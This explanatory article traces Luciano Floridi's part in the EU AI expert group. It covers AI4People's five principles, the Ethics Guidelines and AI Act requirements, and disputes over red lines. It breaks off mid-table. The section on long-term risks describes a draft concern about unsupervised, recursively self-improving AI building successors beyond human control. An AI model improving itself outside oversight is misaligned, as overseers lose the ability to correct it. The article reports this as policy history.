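# Luciano Floridi and the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI

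## The expert group and Floridi's part in it

The European Commission appointed the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018 to advise it on AI. Luciano Floridi, then Professor of Philosophy and Ethics of Information at the University of Oxford, was one of them. The group's best-known work is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 8 April 2019, a voluntary code for organisations that build or use AI systems. While Floridi was a member, a separate project, AI4People, published a paper with him as first author that proposed five ethical principles for AI. In his short May 2019 article *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, Floridi wrote that AI4People's research had informed the principles behind the Guidelines.

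Floridi had already tried to interest the EU in the ethics of AI in 2016. In late 2020, he recalled that a remarkable number of people had told him it "was not an issue, that I was wasting their time". EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) quotes the remark but doesn't name the people who turned him away, and the account rests on his memory of events four years earlier. By March 2018, the Commission was advertising for experts on AI, and the fields it wanted included ethics and philosophy.

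### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission described the job in its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, which gave candidates a month to apply and planned for a group of up to 30. It chose 52 members instead, from nearly 500 applications, according to its announcement of 14 June 2018, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*.

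The group had to write a set of ethics guidelines and a report advising on policy. The guidelines were to cover matters such as fairness, safety, the future of work and the effect of AI on the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The policy advice became the Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI (the Recommendations). The Guidelines are for people who develop, deploy or use AI in their work, while the Recommendations deal with investment and regulation and are for the EU institutions and national governments.

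The members also had to steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the Commission opened on the day it announced the appointments. Anyone could join, and about a thousand people had done so by the time the expert group first met. Steering the forum meant writing blog posts, answering questions, and asking users for help with particular passages. The public could also comment on the draft Guidelines through the forum.

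All of this was advice. According to a footnote in the call, the reports "will not bind the Commission to any specific follow up", as is normal for such groups. The Commission has about 700 of them and rarely devotes a Communication to a group's work, according to Smuha (2019) in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. A Communication is a formal policy statement that needs the agreement of all the commissioners. The Commission did adopt one welcoming the Guidelines, on the day they came out. But in April 2020, two months after the Commission issued a White Paper on AI policy, two ethicists from the expert group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

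### From the first meeting to the end of the mandate

The expert group first met on 27 June 2018 in Brussels. The Commission appointed Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, to chair it. The group had to draft the Guidelines by the end of the year and revise them by March 2019, nine months in all. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, saw the drafting up close and is hardly neutral, but even she calls this very short. She also reports heavy criticism of the timetable, some of it from members. She compares the group with a Commission group on digital technology and the labour market, which also had nine months but only nine members.

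The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and took comments for six weeks. It received more than 500 responses through an online form, and officials from the member states gave their views at a meeting on 22 January 2019. The group finished the text at its ninth meeting, on 18 and 19 March, and the final version appeared on 8 April.

The group's members adopted the Guidelines by consensus, as their rules of procedure required unless consensus proved impossible. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. However, the first page of the Guidelines carries a notice that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them. A signature, including Floridi's, therefore shows that the member accepted the document as a whole, but not that the member wanted any particular sentence in it or was content with what had been removed.

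The Recommendations followed on 26 June 2019, with 33 proposals. On the same day the Commission launched a pilot of the assessment list, the checklist that forms the last chapter of the Guidelines. The members had wanted to test the list on real cases before releasing it but ran out of time, so they proposed testing it afterwards. Organisations had until 1 December 2019 to try it on their own systems and report back through a survey, interviews or the AI Alliance.

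The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year to make room for this. The mandate ended in July 2020. That month, according to the European Commission, the group presented a revised checklist, available as a web tool, and a supplement applying the Recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing. The membership had changed slightly by then. The Commission filled vacancies from a reserve list, but the final group had 50 experts, according to commissioner Thierry Breton's reply to the European Parliament, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022).

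### How the Guidelines are built

"Trustworthy AI" is a technical term in the Guidelines that covers the people and processes around a system as well as the software. It has three components. Trustworthy AI is lawful, meaning it complies with applicable laws. It is ethical, meaning it also respects ethical principles and values where the law has gaps or is out of date. And it is robust, both technically and socially, since a system built with good intentions can still do harm.

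The AI HLEG arrived at the three-part definition late. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) defined trustworthy AI by only two components, technical robustness and "ethical purpose", and the second combined fundamental rights, existing regulation and ethical values. Many commenters objected that this confused legal requirements with ethical recommendations, and some suspected that the group was offering ethics in place of regulation. The group had a small legal task force go through the text, and being lawful and being ethical became separate conditions.

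After the definition, the text moves from the abstract to the concrete in three chapters. The first bases four ethical principles on the fundamental rights set out in the EU treaties and the Charter. The second derives seven requirements from those principles. The third is the assessment list, which breaks each requirement down into questions for the people who build or run a system.

Suppose a company wants software to rank job applicants. (The example is not the group's own, though its members did single out the imbalance of power between employers and employees in the draft.) The reasoning starts with the right not to suffer discrimination. The principle of fairness follows from that right, and a requirement that includes avoiding unfair bias follows from the principle. None of these gives a personnel manager specific steps to take, but at the level of the checklist, the requirement becomes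 a set of questions that someone can investigate. Were women or older people scarce in the hiring records that the developers used to train the software? Has anyone compared the scores it gives to different groups? Can a rejected applicant ask for a person to review the decision?

The requirements can conflict. To find out whether the software marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, the company needs to know who belongs to that minority, but collecting that data raises privacy concerns. The group had noticed this conflict between correcting bias and protecting privacy in the draft, and after the consultation it added a section on trade-offs. The company should weigh the options and be open about its choice. If it cannot find an ethically acceptable balance, it should not go ahead with the system in that form.

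The Guidelines are voluntary, so they use no wording stronger than "should." A company that doesn't use the checklist breaks no rule by skipping it, although it may well break EU law on discrimination or data protection, which applies to hiring software regardless. The draft carried a notice that it was neither legally binding nor an official Commission document, and the final version was still the work of an independent group.

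Critics attacked the guidelines for being non-binding as soon as the draft appeared. Smuha thinks this criticism was misdirected, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group has no power to make law. Smuha is right about the group's legal powers, so the question is why the Commission chose to ask for guidelines first. Smuha also points out that the same experts took up binding rules in the Recommendations, where they asked the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

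### The philosophers, and where Floridi sat

Few of the 52 were philosophers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, an item on a news site for the profession, has five names:

- Luciano Floridi, of Oxford
- Thomas Metzinger, Professor of Theoretical Philosophy at the University of Mainz
- Mark Coeckelbergh, Professor of Philosophy of Media and Technology at the University of Vienna
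- Aimee van Wynsberghe, who taught ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology
- Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law and legal philosophy at Würzburg

Metzinger counted four. He gave no names, and the missing one may be Hilgendorf, who is as much a lawyer as a philosopher.

Metzinger and another member, Urs Bergmann, led the drafting work on "red lines", uses of AI that should be ruled out whatever their benefits. He later criticized the Guidelines publicly. In slides for a European Parliament panel in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) called them "strongly industry-dominated" and short-sighted, but also much better than anything China or the United States had.

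The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list Floridi among the group's 52 members. He was one of eight who were absent with apologies, while the other 44 attended. The AI HLEG's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* allowed the Commission to replace anyone who missed two meetings in a row, but Floridi evidently kept his seat, since he declared his membership in his article the following May.

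Floridi probably sat on the group in a personal capacity, but none of the documents discussed here confirms it. The Commission's call provided for three kinds of member: individuals acting in a personal capacity, individuals representing an interest shared by several organisations, and organisations, which sent representatives. Members of the first kind had to act independently and in the public interest, and to disclose anything that might create a conflict of interest. EUobserver describes these duties and then reports Floridi's view that he had no such conflict, which implies that he was a personal-capacity member but does not state it. The minutes don't show his capacity because they give only personal names, even for people who represented companies. His professorship doesn't settle the question either, since universities could apply as organisations.

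At the first meeting, the Commission divided the members into two working groups. Nozha Boujemaa led Working Group 1, on the Guidelines, and Barry O'Sullivan led Working Group 2, on the Recommendations. The minutes do not record which group Floridi or any other member joined. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of the Commission's public register entry, shows no sub-groups.

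By October the work had split further, into twelve sub-groups, four for the Guidelines and eight for the Recommendations. The slides for that month's meeting in Helsinki, the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), list two rapporteurs for each sub-group, who led the drafting of that part. Floridi is not among them. The rapporteurs for core values, the sub-group where a list of ethical principles would most obviously fit, were van Wynsberghe and the legal scholar Nicolas Petit.

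Members who did not lead a sub-group could also write for one. In November the European Commission told all members to join the core writing teams of two sub-groups. It said it needed more written contributions and asked those who had not yet done so to tell Smuha their choice. If Floridi complied, he helped draft two parts of the group's work, but the published papers do not show which two.

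## From Floridi's five principles to the seven requirements

The clearest evidence of Floridi's influence is in the draft of December 2018, where the expert group took five ethical principles from AI4People and named the project as their source. The group later dropped one of the five, renamed three, and reorganised the practical requirements under them, so the later texts follow AI4People less closely than the draft does.

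### Forty-seven principles under five headings

AI4People started in February 2018 as a project of Atomium, a European institute for science, media and democracy. Floridi chaired its scientific committee of twelve experts, and Josh Cowls, a colleague at Oxford, was the rapporteur. Many organisations had already published principles for AI, and the committee saw little use in writing another set from scratch. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, compared six existing lists instead:

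- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference in January 2017 under the auspices of the Future of Life Institute
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, from the University of Montreal (November 2017)
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE (December 2017)
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the Commission (March 2018)
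- five principles in a report by a House of Lords committee (April 2018)
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society organisations

Floridi and Cowls later explained the choice in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). Each list had to be less than three years old, deal with AI's effects on society as a whole, and come from a reputable organisation of at least national scope. They excluded the Asilomar principles on how to conduct research and the Partnership's tenets about its internal aims, which left 47 principles. They acknowledged that all six lists came from Western liberal democracies or from global initiatives, and that the framework would benefit from the views of other cultures.

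The committee found that the 47 principles overlapped heavily and could be compared with four that medical ethicists already used. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had set out the four in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

Beneficence means doing good. For AI, the committee took this to include people's well-being and dignity and the state of the planet. Non-maleficence means doing no harm, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse. The harm the lists mentioned most often was loss of privacy. These are separate duties, since a system can benefit most of its users and still expose some to harm.

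In medicine, autonomy is the patient's right to decide about treatment. People who use AI willingly give up some decisions, so the committee adapted the principle to mean that humans should keep the power to choose which decisions they delegate and be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Justice in medicine usually concerns who gets treatment. In the AI lists, it had three meanings: using AI to correct past wrongs such as discrimination, sharing its benefits, and preventing new harms such as damage to existing social structures.

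The committee added explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). Floridi and colleagues argued that the other four principles depend on it. Without some understanding of what a system does, nobody can tell whether it is doing good or harm. People can't make an informed choice to delegate a decision unless they know how the system would make it. When something goes wrong, justice requires someone to answer for it, which means finding out why it happened.

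Little of the substance was new. The first four principles came from medicine, and the six lists already included transparency, accountability or intelligibility, in various words. The committee's contribution was to reduce a confusing number of principles to five and to name the fifth.

The work was also early enough to influence the expert group. Cowls and Floridi presented the analysis in a working paper dated 19 June 2018, just over a week before the group first met. The paper itself appeared on 26 November, three weeks before the draft.

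### The five principles in the draft

The AI HLEG adopted all five of AI4People's principles, kept their names, and wrote that the project had "proposed and justified" them. It cited the paper in four footnotes. In one, it credited the paper with the concept of "explicability", where other writers normally used "explainability", and in another with the idea that "environmental friendliness" is a stronger standard than sustainability. The group justified the borrowing by pointing to the benefits of convergence, because five broad principles could accommodate most of what other organisations had proposed.

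The group wrote its own explanations of the principles, though. Under beneficence, it listed prosperity and "wealth maximization" among the ways AI could improve well-being. Under autonomy, it included the rights to know when one is interacting with an AI system, to opt out and to withdraw, none of which is in AI4People's account. For explicability, it wanted openness about business models as well as technology, so that people would know what the developers intended.

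Four of the paper's thirteen authors were members of the expert group: Floridi, the roboticist Raja Chatila, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. They were well placed to propose the five principles, but the published documents don't show who did. The two rapporteurs for the sub-group on core values, van Wynsberghe and Petit, were not AI4People authors.

### What became of beneficence

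The final Guidelines have four principles, listed in the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The first three are AI4People's autonomy, non-maleficence and justice in plainer words. Explicability kept its unusual name, and it is the most recognisable part of the framework to survive because it was the only principle AI4People had added to the four from medical ethics.

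Beneficence disappeared from the list. Smuha ranks it among the most controversial points in the group's discussions, along with whether to treat human-level AI as a concern. She writes that members often didn't divide on such points according to the interests they represented, so it isn't safe to assume that the companies removed beneficence over everyone else's objections. She doesn't report the arguments on either side.

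Some of its content seems to have moved from the principles to the requirements. The final requirements include one on societal and environmental well-being, which has no counterpart among the ten in the draft. One of its sub-headings is "sustainability and environmental friendliness", two terms that the group had distinguished in the draft, crediting AI4People.

The final Guidelines probably did not keep the draft's acknowledgement of AI4People in the same form. Floridi's May 2019 article discusses and cites the final Guidelines, but it cites the draft to support his statement that AI4People's research had informed the principles. He would have had little reason to cite a superseded version if the final one had contained the same acknowledgement.

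Later that year, Floridi and Cowls wrote that the Guidelines had "largely adopted" their framework. In a table, they credited the expert group with all five principles, citing the draft and the final version together. The draft does have all five, but the final version omits beneficence.

### Ten requirements become seven

The group also changed the requirements. Its draft listed ten, in alphabetical order to stress that they were equally important. By April 2019 it had merged most of them into broader ones and added well-being. The first two columns below show how the lists correspond. The third gives the AI4People principle that seems closest to each requirement, though these matches are a matter of interpretation.

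| Final Guidelines, April 2019 | Draft, December 2018 | Closest AI4People principle |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety | Non-maleficence |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance | Non-maleficence |
| Transparency | Transparency | Explicability |
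| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all | Justice |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Beneficence |
| Accountability | Accountability | Explicability |

The AI4People committee made its five principles broad enough to cover every item in six different lists, so almost any sensible requirement will fit under one of them. The third column therefore doesn't show that the requirements came from AI4People too. The Guidelines may also have had less influence than Floridi and Cowls claim when they say that the document helped shape the OECD's AI principles, which reached 42 countries. Their table shows all five principles in the OECD's text, but this would be likely even if the Guidelines had no influence on it.

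In its draft, the AI HLEG credits the philosopher Ibo van de Poel with the framework it used to translate values into design requirements. AI4People had instead used its principles to develop twenty policy recommendations, such as a new EU oversight agency for AI. Some of these overlap with the requirements. Floridi and colleagues called for audits to detect unfair bias and for a way to compensate people harmed by AI, and the final requirement on accountability includes both auditability and redress. However, accountability was already in the EGE and IEEE lists, so AI4People was not the only possible source.

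The seven requirements are therefore best credited to the expert group as a whole. Floridi may have drafted parts of them, but no document attributes any requirement to him. AI4People deserves some credit for the higher-level principles and perhaps for the phrase about environmental friendliness.

Floridi's 2019 article blurs the difference between principles and requirements. In its only figure, which Floridi adapted from a Commission press release, the seven requirements are correctly labeled as such, but he captioned them as "the seven ethical principles grounding the EU" Guidelines. In the sentence that refers readers to the figure, he wrote that AI4People's research had informed these principles, so a reader could easily conclude that the project was behind all seven.

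### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's software rejects someone's loan application. Floridi and colleagues cite automated decisions about creditworthiness as a common use of AI in which people may come to see the system as beyond human understanding and control. Under the principle of explicability, someone should be able to explain how the software reached the refusal, and someone should be responsible for that refusal. They recommended that people in this position be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation".

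In the draft, the AI HLEG wrote that individuals could also request evidence of the basic parameters and instructions that went into the system. Its transparency requirement called for the ability to describe, inspect and reproduce how the software makes decisions. The checklist added a more specific test of what the software would have decided in a different case, such as for an applicant from another subgroup.

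In the final guidelines, transparency requires traceability, explainability and communication. For the loan, traceability means the bank keeps records that let someone reconstruct how it reached the refusal. Explainability means it can give the applicant reasons, and communication means it tells the applicant about the software and its limits. Challenging the refusal comes under accountability, which includes redress.

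The AI Act turned part of this voluntary guidance into law. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it properly, but does not give the applicant an explanation. Under Article 86, applicants can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

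The right in Article 86 is close to what AI4People recommended in 2018, but the similarity does not prove that one came from the other. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this right; legislators added it during the negotiations.

### The requirements in the AI Act

In its Recommendations, the expert group had asked the Commission to consider making several of the group's requirements binding. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wrote that the proposal's minimum requirements were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines of the HLEG" (quoted in Anderson 2022, *Some Ethical Reflections on the EU AI Act*). Floridi went further in *The European Legislation on AI* (2021), writing that the proposal "explicitly adopts" the group's guidelines.

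The Commission's word, "derived", is more accurate. For high-risk systems, the proposal contained binding duties on data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security, which correspond to much of the expert group's list. But societal and environmental well-being, the requirement closest to beneficence, had the least success in becoming law. The proposal contained no general duty to promote it and left environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct. Anderson quotes a warning from the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that the Act might even prevent future efforts to regulate AI's carbon emissions.

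Floridi approved of the proposal's basis in human dignity and fundamental rights, and of the value it placed on AI as a tool against climate change. But he thought the Commission could do much more for people harmed by AI systems, and he pointed out that a process for redress had been one of AI4People's main recommendations.

Anderson doubts that the Act has any ethical foundation. Anderson argues that the Commission's primary objective was a single market with consistent rules, which it could have achieved without any ethics, and that the consultations favoured large companies, which had more resources and technical knowledge than ordinary citizens. If so, the appeal to the Guidelines was a "respectable veneer" on rules that the Commission wanted for other reasons. Anderson may be right about the Commission's motives, but the Commission could still have taken particular duties, such as human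 oversight, from the expert group's list.

Recital 27, in the preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act, mentions all seven requirements, including societal and environmental well-being. It calls them "seven non-binding ethical principles", the same label Floridi had used in 2019. It encourages companies and standards bodies to take them into account and says they should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. It credits the expert group but doesn't mention AI4People or Floridi. As Floridi noted in 2021, recitals only help to interpret a law, so this one does not oblige companies to meet any of the seven requirements.

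The binding rules are in the articles, which take effect in stages. Most duties on high-risk systems, including credit scoring, were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like credit scoring. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions.

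### The open letter of November 2023

Floridi raised AI4People's role again during the final negotiations on the Act. France, Italy and Germany wanted the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to follow their own codes of conduct instead of binding rules. On 26 November 2023, five years to the day after the AI4People paper appeared, Floridi and Atomium's president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, wrote to the leaders of the three countries. Chatila, Dignum and five more of Floridi's co-authors on the paper also signed the letter.

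The AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that companies that regulate themselves may put profit before public safety, and that nobody had settled who would monitor their codes. Separate codes would also lead to inconsistent standards, making compliance more expensive. The signatories warned that the EU could lose its lead in regulating AI if there were further delay.

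Near the end of the letter, the signatories wrote that AI4People's framework had "guided the initial work" of the expert group. This is defensible as a claim about the initial work, since the five principles did shape the first chapter of the group's draft. But Smuha names the EGE's statement as the group's first theoretical input. A representative of the EGE presented it at the first meeting, which Floridi missed, and the group continued to build on it afterwards. Both accounts can be true, because the EGE's statement was one of the six lists that AI4People had compared, and in its draft the group described AI4People's principles as a synthesis of the EGE's and others. Even so, the letter's claim is about the principles, and the AI Act, which the signatories were defending, drew mainly on the requirements.

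## The removal of red lines and of long-term risks

While preparing the final Guidelines, the expert group abandoned red lines as well as beneficence, and it reduced its examples of long-term risks, such as AI that improves itself without supervision, to a footnote. Metzinger had worked on both red lines and long-term risks and complained about both changes. Different people pressed for each change, and Floridi is mentioned only in connection with the one to long-term risks.

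### The list of red lines

Metzinger described the work on red lines to Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, an article that the research organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English soon after the Guidelines came out. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, held several workshops and arrived at a list that included:

- research on autonomous weapons
- scoring citizens, as in China
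- identifying people automatically by facial recognition
- AI systems that operate in disguise

All four subjects are in the draft of December 2018, but under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". The AI HLEG noted at the start of that section that its members had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns, and it asked the public for help. It warned that it might shorten the list. It also wrote of a balance between what can and what should be done with AI, which is already quite different from a list of things to rule out.

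The wording varies a good deal between concerns and is firmest on covert AI. The group said that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and that developers are responsible for ensuring this. The same passage asks for careful ethical assessment of human-like robots and cites a paper that Metzinger co-wrote. On facial recognition, the group accepted that identifying people is sometimes desirable, for instance to detect fraud or terrorist financing. But it said developers should assume that people had not consented to identification unless existing law or the protection of core values clearly justified it.

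The group attached so many conditions to its concern about citizen scoring that it is hard to say what it objected to. The heading alone limits the concern to scoring that is "normative", on a mass scale, without consent and "in deviation of fundamental rights". For scoring in a limited area of life, the group asked for transparency and, ideally, an opt-out. Yet a few pages earlier, in its account of fundamental rights, it had set what amounted to a red line by writing that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government".

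The group supported a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 that called for a common, legally binding position on autonomous weapons. The group feared an uncontrollable arms race, but also noted that such weapons could reduce collateral damage, for example by sparing children.

In the final Guidelines, the critical concerns moved from the chapter on principles to the end of the document, after examples of the good that AI can do. Smuha mentions covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons among the concerns that remained. According to Klöver and Fanta, the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" do not appear anywhere in the text.

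Metzinger's claim that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles is wrong if taken literally. Smuha quotes a sentence from the final version saying that "Certain fundamental rights and correlated principles are absolute", with human dignity as the example, and a company that can find no acceptable trade-off is supposed to stop. Metzinger's practical complaint is stronger, because without a red line the company itself judges whether its product respects those principles. A company that wants to sell face-recognition cameras to a city may agree that dignity is absolute and still conclude that its cameras respect it.

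### Who pressed for the change

Three years later, EUobserver published a more detailed account. After several meetings, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the group's chair, told Metzinger to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses of AI. Metzinger said industry representatives then gave an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document ..."

Such a threat would have been hard to ignore. As Smuha points out, the consensus rule kept any one set of members from imposing its views on the rest. But it also helped anyone who wanted to keep something out. Companies held nearly half the seats and were expected to apply the Guidelines voluntarily, so the Guidelines would have had little use if the companies had abandoned them.

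Ursula Pachl represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology industry association DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed and that AI was presented positively. Pachl was hardly neutral, since she and Bonefeld-Dahl were about to share responsibility for drafting the Recommendations and already disagreed about the need for new laws.

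Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and did not respond to EUobserver. Google, Microsoft and Google's representative in the group, Jacob Uszkoreit, did not respond to EUobserver either. Neither article includes a reply from Ala-Pietilä.

Two members say that industry pressed for the change. The documents are consistent with this but show only the result. Metzinger seems to be the only source for the chair's instruction and the threat to leave. Neither article gives a date for the ultimatum. If it led to "critical concerns" replacing "red lines", it came before 18 December 2018, when the draft already had the weaker heading. It may instead have come later, over wording that remained elsewhere in the text.

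The dispute was also not simply between philosophers and companies, since Bergmann worked for a company. Neither article ties Floridi to the removal of the red lines. EUobserver discusses his funding at length and the red lines a little further on, without connecting them.

Floridi's few remarks about bans concern the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. He chose not to analyse its list of banned uses, which he called "more or less complete and loop-holy", but he wrote that police abuse of real-time biometric identification was a "bad thing" that should not be put into operation. He objected that the proposal used "high-risk" both for systems like this, which should be resisted, and for systems such as self-driving cars, which are good to have but need resilience because they are dangerous when they fail.

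He was more cautious about the ban on AI that distorts people's behaviour in harmful ways. He approved of its intent but thought its wording was vague, so an overly strict reading might outlaw harmless systems. He accepted that the law should prohibit some uses of AI but worried about how it defined them. These views don't show what he said about red lines in 2018.

### The passage on long-term risks

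The other dispute was over section 5.5 of the draft, "Potential longer-term concerns". In a warning attached to the section, the AI HLEG called it "highly controversial" among its members. The section acknowledges that all current AI is limited to particular domains and depends on trained people to specify its targets. It then gives three examples of developments that seemed very distant and perhaps very improbable but could do great harm.

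The first is artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems that may have subjective experience. According to a footnote, such systems could suffer on a large scale, and people might have to grant them rights. The group admitted that no theory of consciousness was widely accepted, but added that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had declared that they aimed to build a conscious machine.

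The second long-term risk is artificial moral agents, by which the group meant systems that reach their own moral judgments and act on them. Such systems could make it harder to keep responsibility with humans.

The third is "Unsupervised Recursively Self-Improving Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can. The group was concerned that such a system might develop a more powerful successor, which might develop another, and so on. Even if the original designers had carefully built in human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived each redesign.

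Smuha calls AGI and moral agents the most blatant case of conflicting comments in the public consultation, and she writes that the members also argued about them until "the last hour of the last meeting". They largely agreed that long-term risks deserved assessment, but could not settle whether AGI and moral agents were among those risks.

According to a footnote in the final text, as given in the English version of Klöver and Fanta's article, some members thought strong AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence could also be examples of "such long-term risks", while "many others consider this unrealistic". Klöver and Fanta write that the section on long-term risks disappeared completely. That is probably an exaggeration, because "such long-term risks" must refer to something in the main text. The general idea seems to have stayed there, while the examples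 were moved to the footnote as a minority's opinion.

### The reported threat to withdraw

Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw from the group if these concerns stayed in the document. They don't say who told them. Their article draws on interviews with Metzinger and other members but quotes neither Floridi nor Dignum.

Floridi has since confirmed part of the story. In 2021 he wrote that scare stories about AI had distracted even the expert group, "where I was among those who strongly insisted" on removing non-scientific statements about fanciful things. His two examples, "artificial consciousness" and AI with "subjective experience", both come from section 5.5. He therefore wanted at least that part of the passage removed and pressed hard for it, as did others.

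Floridi didn't mention a threat to withdraw. "Strongly insisted" could describe one, but it could also describe someone who only argued the point at every meeting. He also didn't say whether he objected equally to the example of self-improving AI, which doesn't depend on a machine having experiences, and he named no allies. None of the accounts discussed here gives Dignum's side.

If the two did threaten to leave, they did not have to act on the threat, since every member signed the final text. Both were academics, which fits Smuha's observation that opinions on AGI often did not follow the interests members represented. Metzinger's account of the red lines, which puts industry on one side, does not necessarily apply to this dispute.

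### Distraction or precaution

Floridi defended the cut partly by arguing that scaremongering had irresponsibly distracted the public and, in early 2017, the European Parliament. The Parliament's work on robots led a group of experts to protest in an open letter to the Commission. The High-Level Expert Group had nine months to write its Guidelines, which left little time to discuss conscious machines.

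Floridi sees AI as a technology for solving problems and performing tasks, and he holds that responsibility for it rests entirely with the people who design, make, sell and use it. He therefore praised the 2021 proposal for leaving out any possibility of giving AI systems legal personality. Someone who treats a system as a conscious being or a moral agent may also start to blame it for what its owners have done.

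Section 5.5 also raised that last worry, listing artificial moral agents as a danger because such systems might take responsibility away from humans. The disagreement with Floridi was about whether a warning would help prevent the confusion or add to it.

Metzinger conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but said that the group should not ignore such grave risks for that reason. Insurers reason in a similar way when they weigh a loss by its probability. A disaster with a one in 10,000 chance of killing ten million people has an expected loss of 1,000 lives, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 1,000, which few governments would ignore.

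Nobody had a figure to replace the one in 10,000. The draft acknowledged this by comparing the risks to "black swans", events so rare that scientific methods cannot compute their probability, so it proposed only keeping these areas in view and funding research to reduce the uncertainty. In an April 2019 newspaper article, extracted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger accused the Guidelines of ignoring long-term risks and of pretending "to know things that nobody really knows". The second charge has some force against the members who called the risks "unrealistic", because that is also a claim about probability.

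Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician outside the group, helped Metzinger prepare some text towards the end of the drafting, but the group used none of it. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a blog post written the day after the guidelines were published, Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment and endorsed his verdict that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks and concrete applications "has been destroyed". The argument about low probabilities comes from Metzinger and the draft, not from Häggström's post.

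Floridi's objection works best against the first example. A company checking its hiring software cannot act on a warning about machine suffering, and no accepted science supported that warning. The objection works less well against the third, because whether an AI system could build a better successor, and whether anyone could control the result, are questions about what software can do. The draft put both examples under one heading, which made them easier to dismiss together.

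### Bans in the Recommendations and the AI Act

The red lines returned sooner than the long-term risks. In the Recommendations of June 2019, less than three months after the Guidelines, the same experts called for bans on certain uses of AI. They also asked the Commission to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" they had been unable to call red lines. Smuha lists proposals on citizen scoring, the surveillance of individuals and making AI systems identify themselves, which cover three of the four items Metzinger had named.

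Even at the time, it was unclear how far the proposed bans went. Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, a copy of an article from The Verge, applied the ban to both practices in its headline. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring and limits* (2019) described the same document as banning scoring but only limiting mass surveillance. Fanny Hidvegi, a member of the expert group who worked for the digital rights organisation Access Now, complained that the document lacked "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms".

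Campaigners continued to use the term. In January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the association European Digital Rights and 61 other organisations sent it a joint letter asking for red lines. According to EPIC's *Civil Society Groups Urge EU to Prohibit Certain Red-Line Uses of AI* (2021), they wanted to prohibit biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and the use of AI at borders.

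The Commission proposed four bans, which covered manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time biometric identification by the police in public places. The Act that legislators adopted in 2024 contained eight. The last of these, according to SpaceDaily, covers inferring people's political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. Malta's data protection authority notes that the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (IDPC, 2025). Companies that break them risk fines of up to 35 million euros or seven percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Solar Daily.

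Metzinger's four items have fared differently:

| Metzinger's list | Draft, December 2018 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
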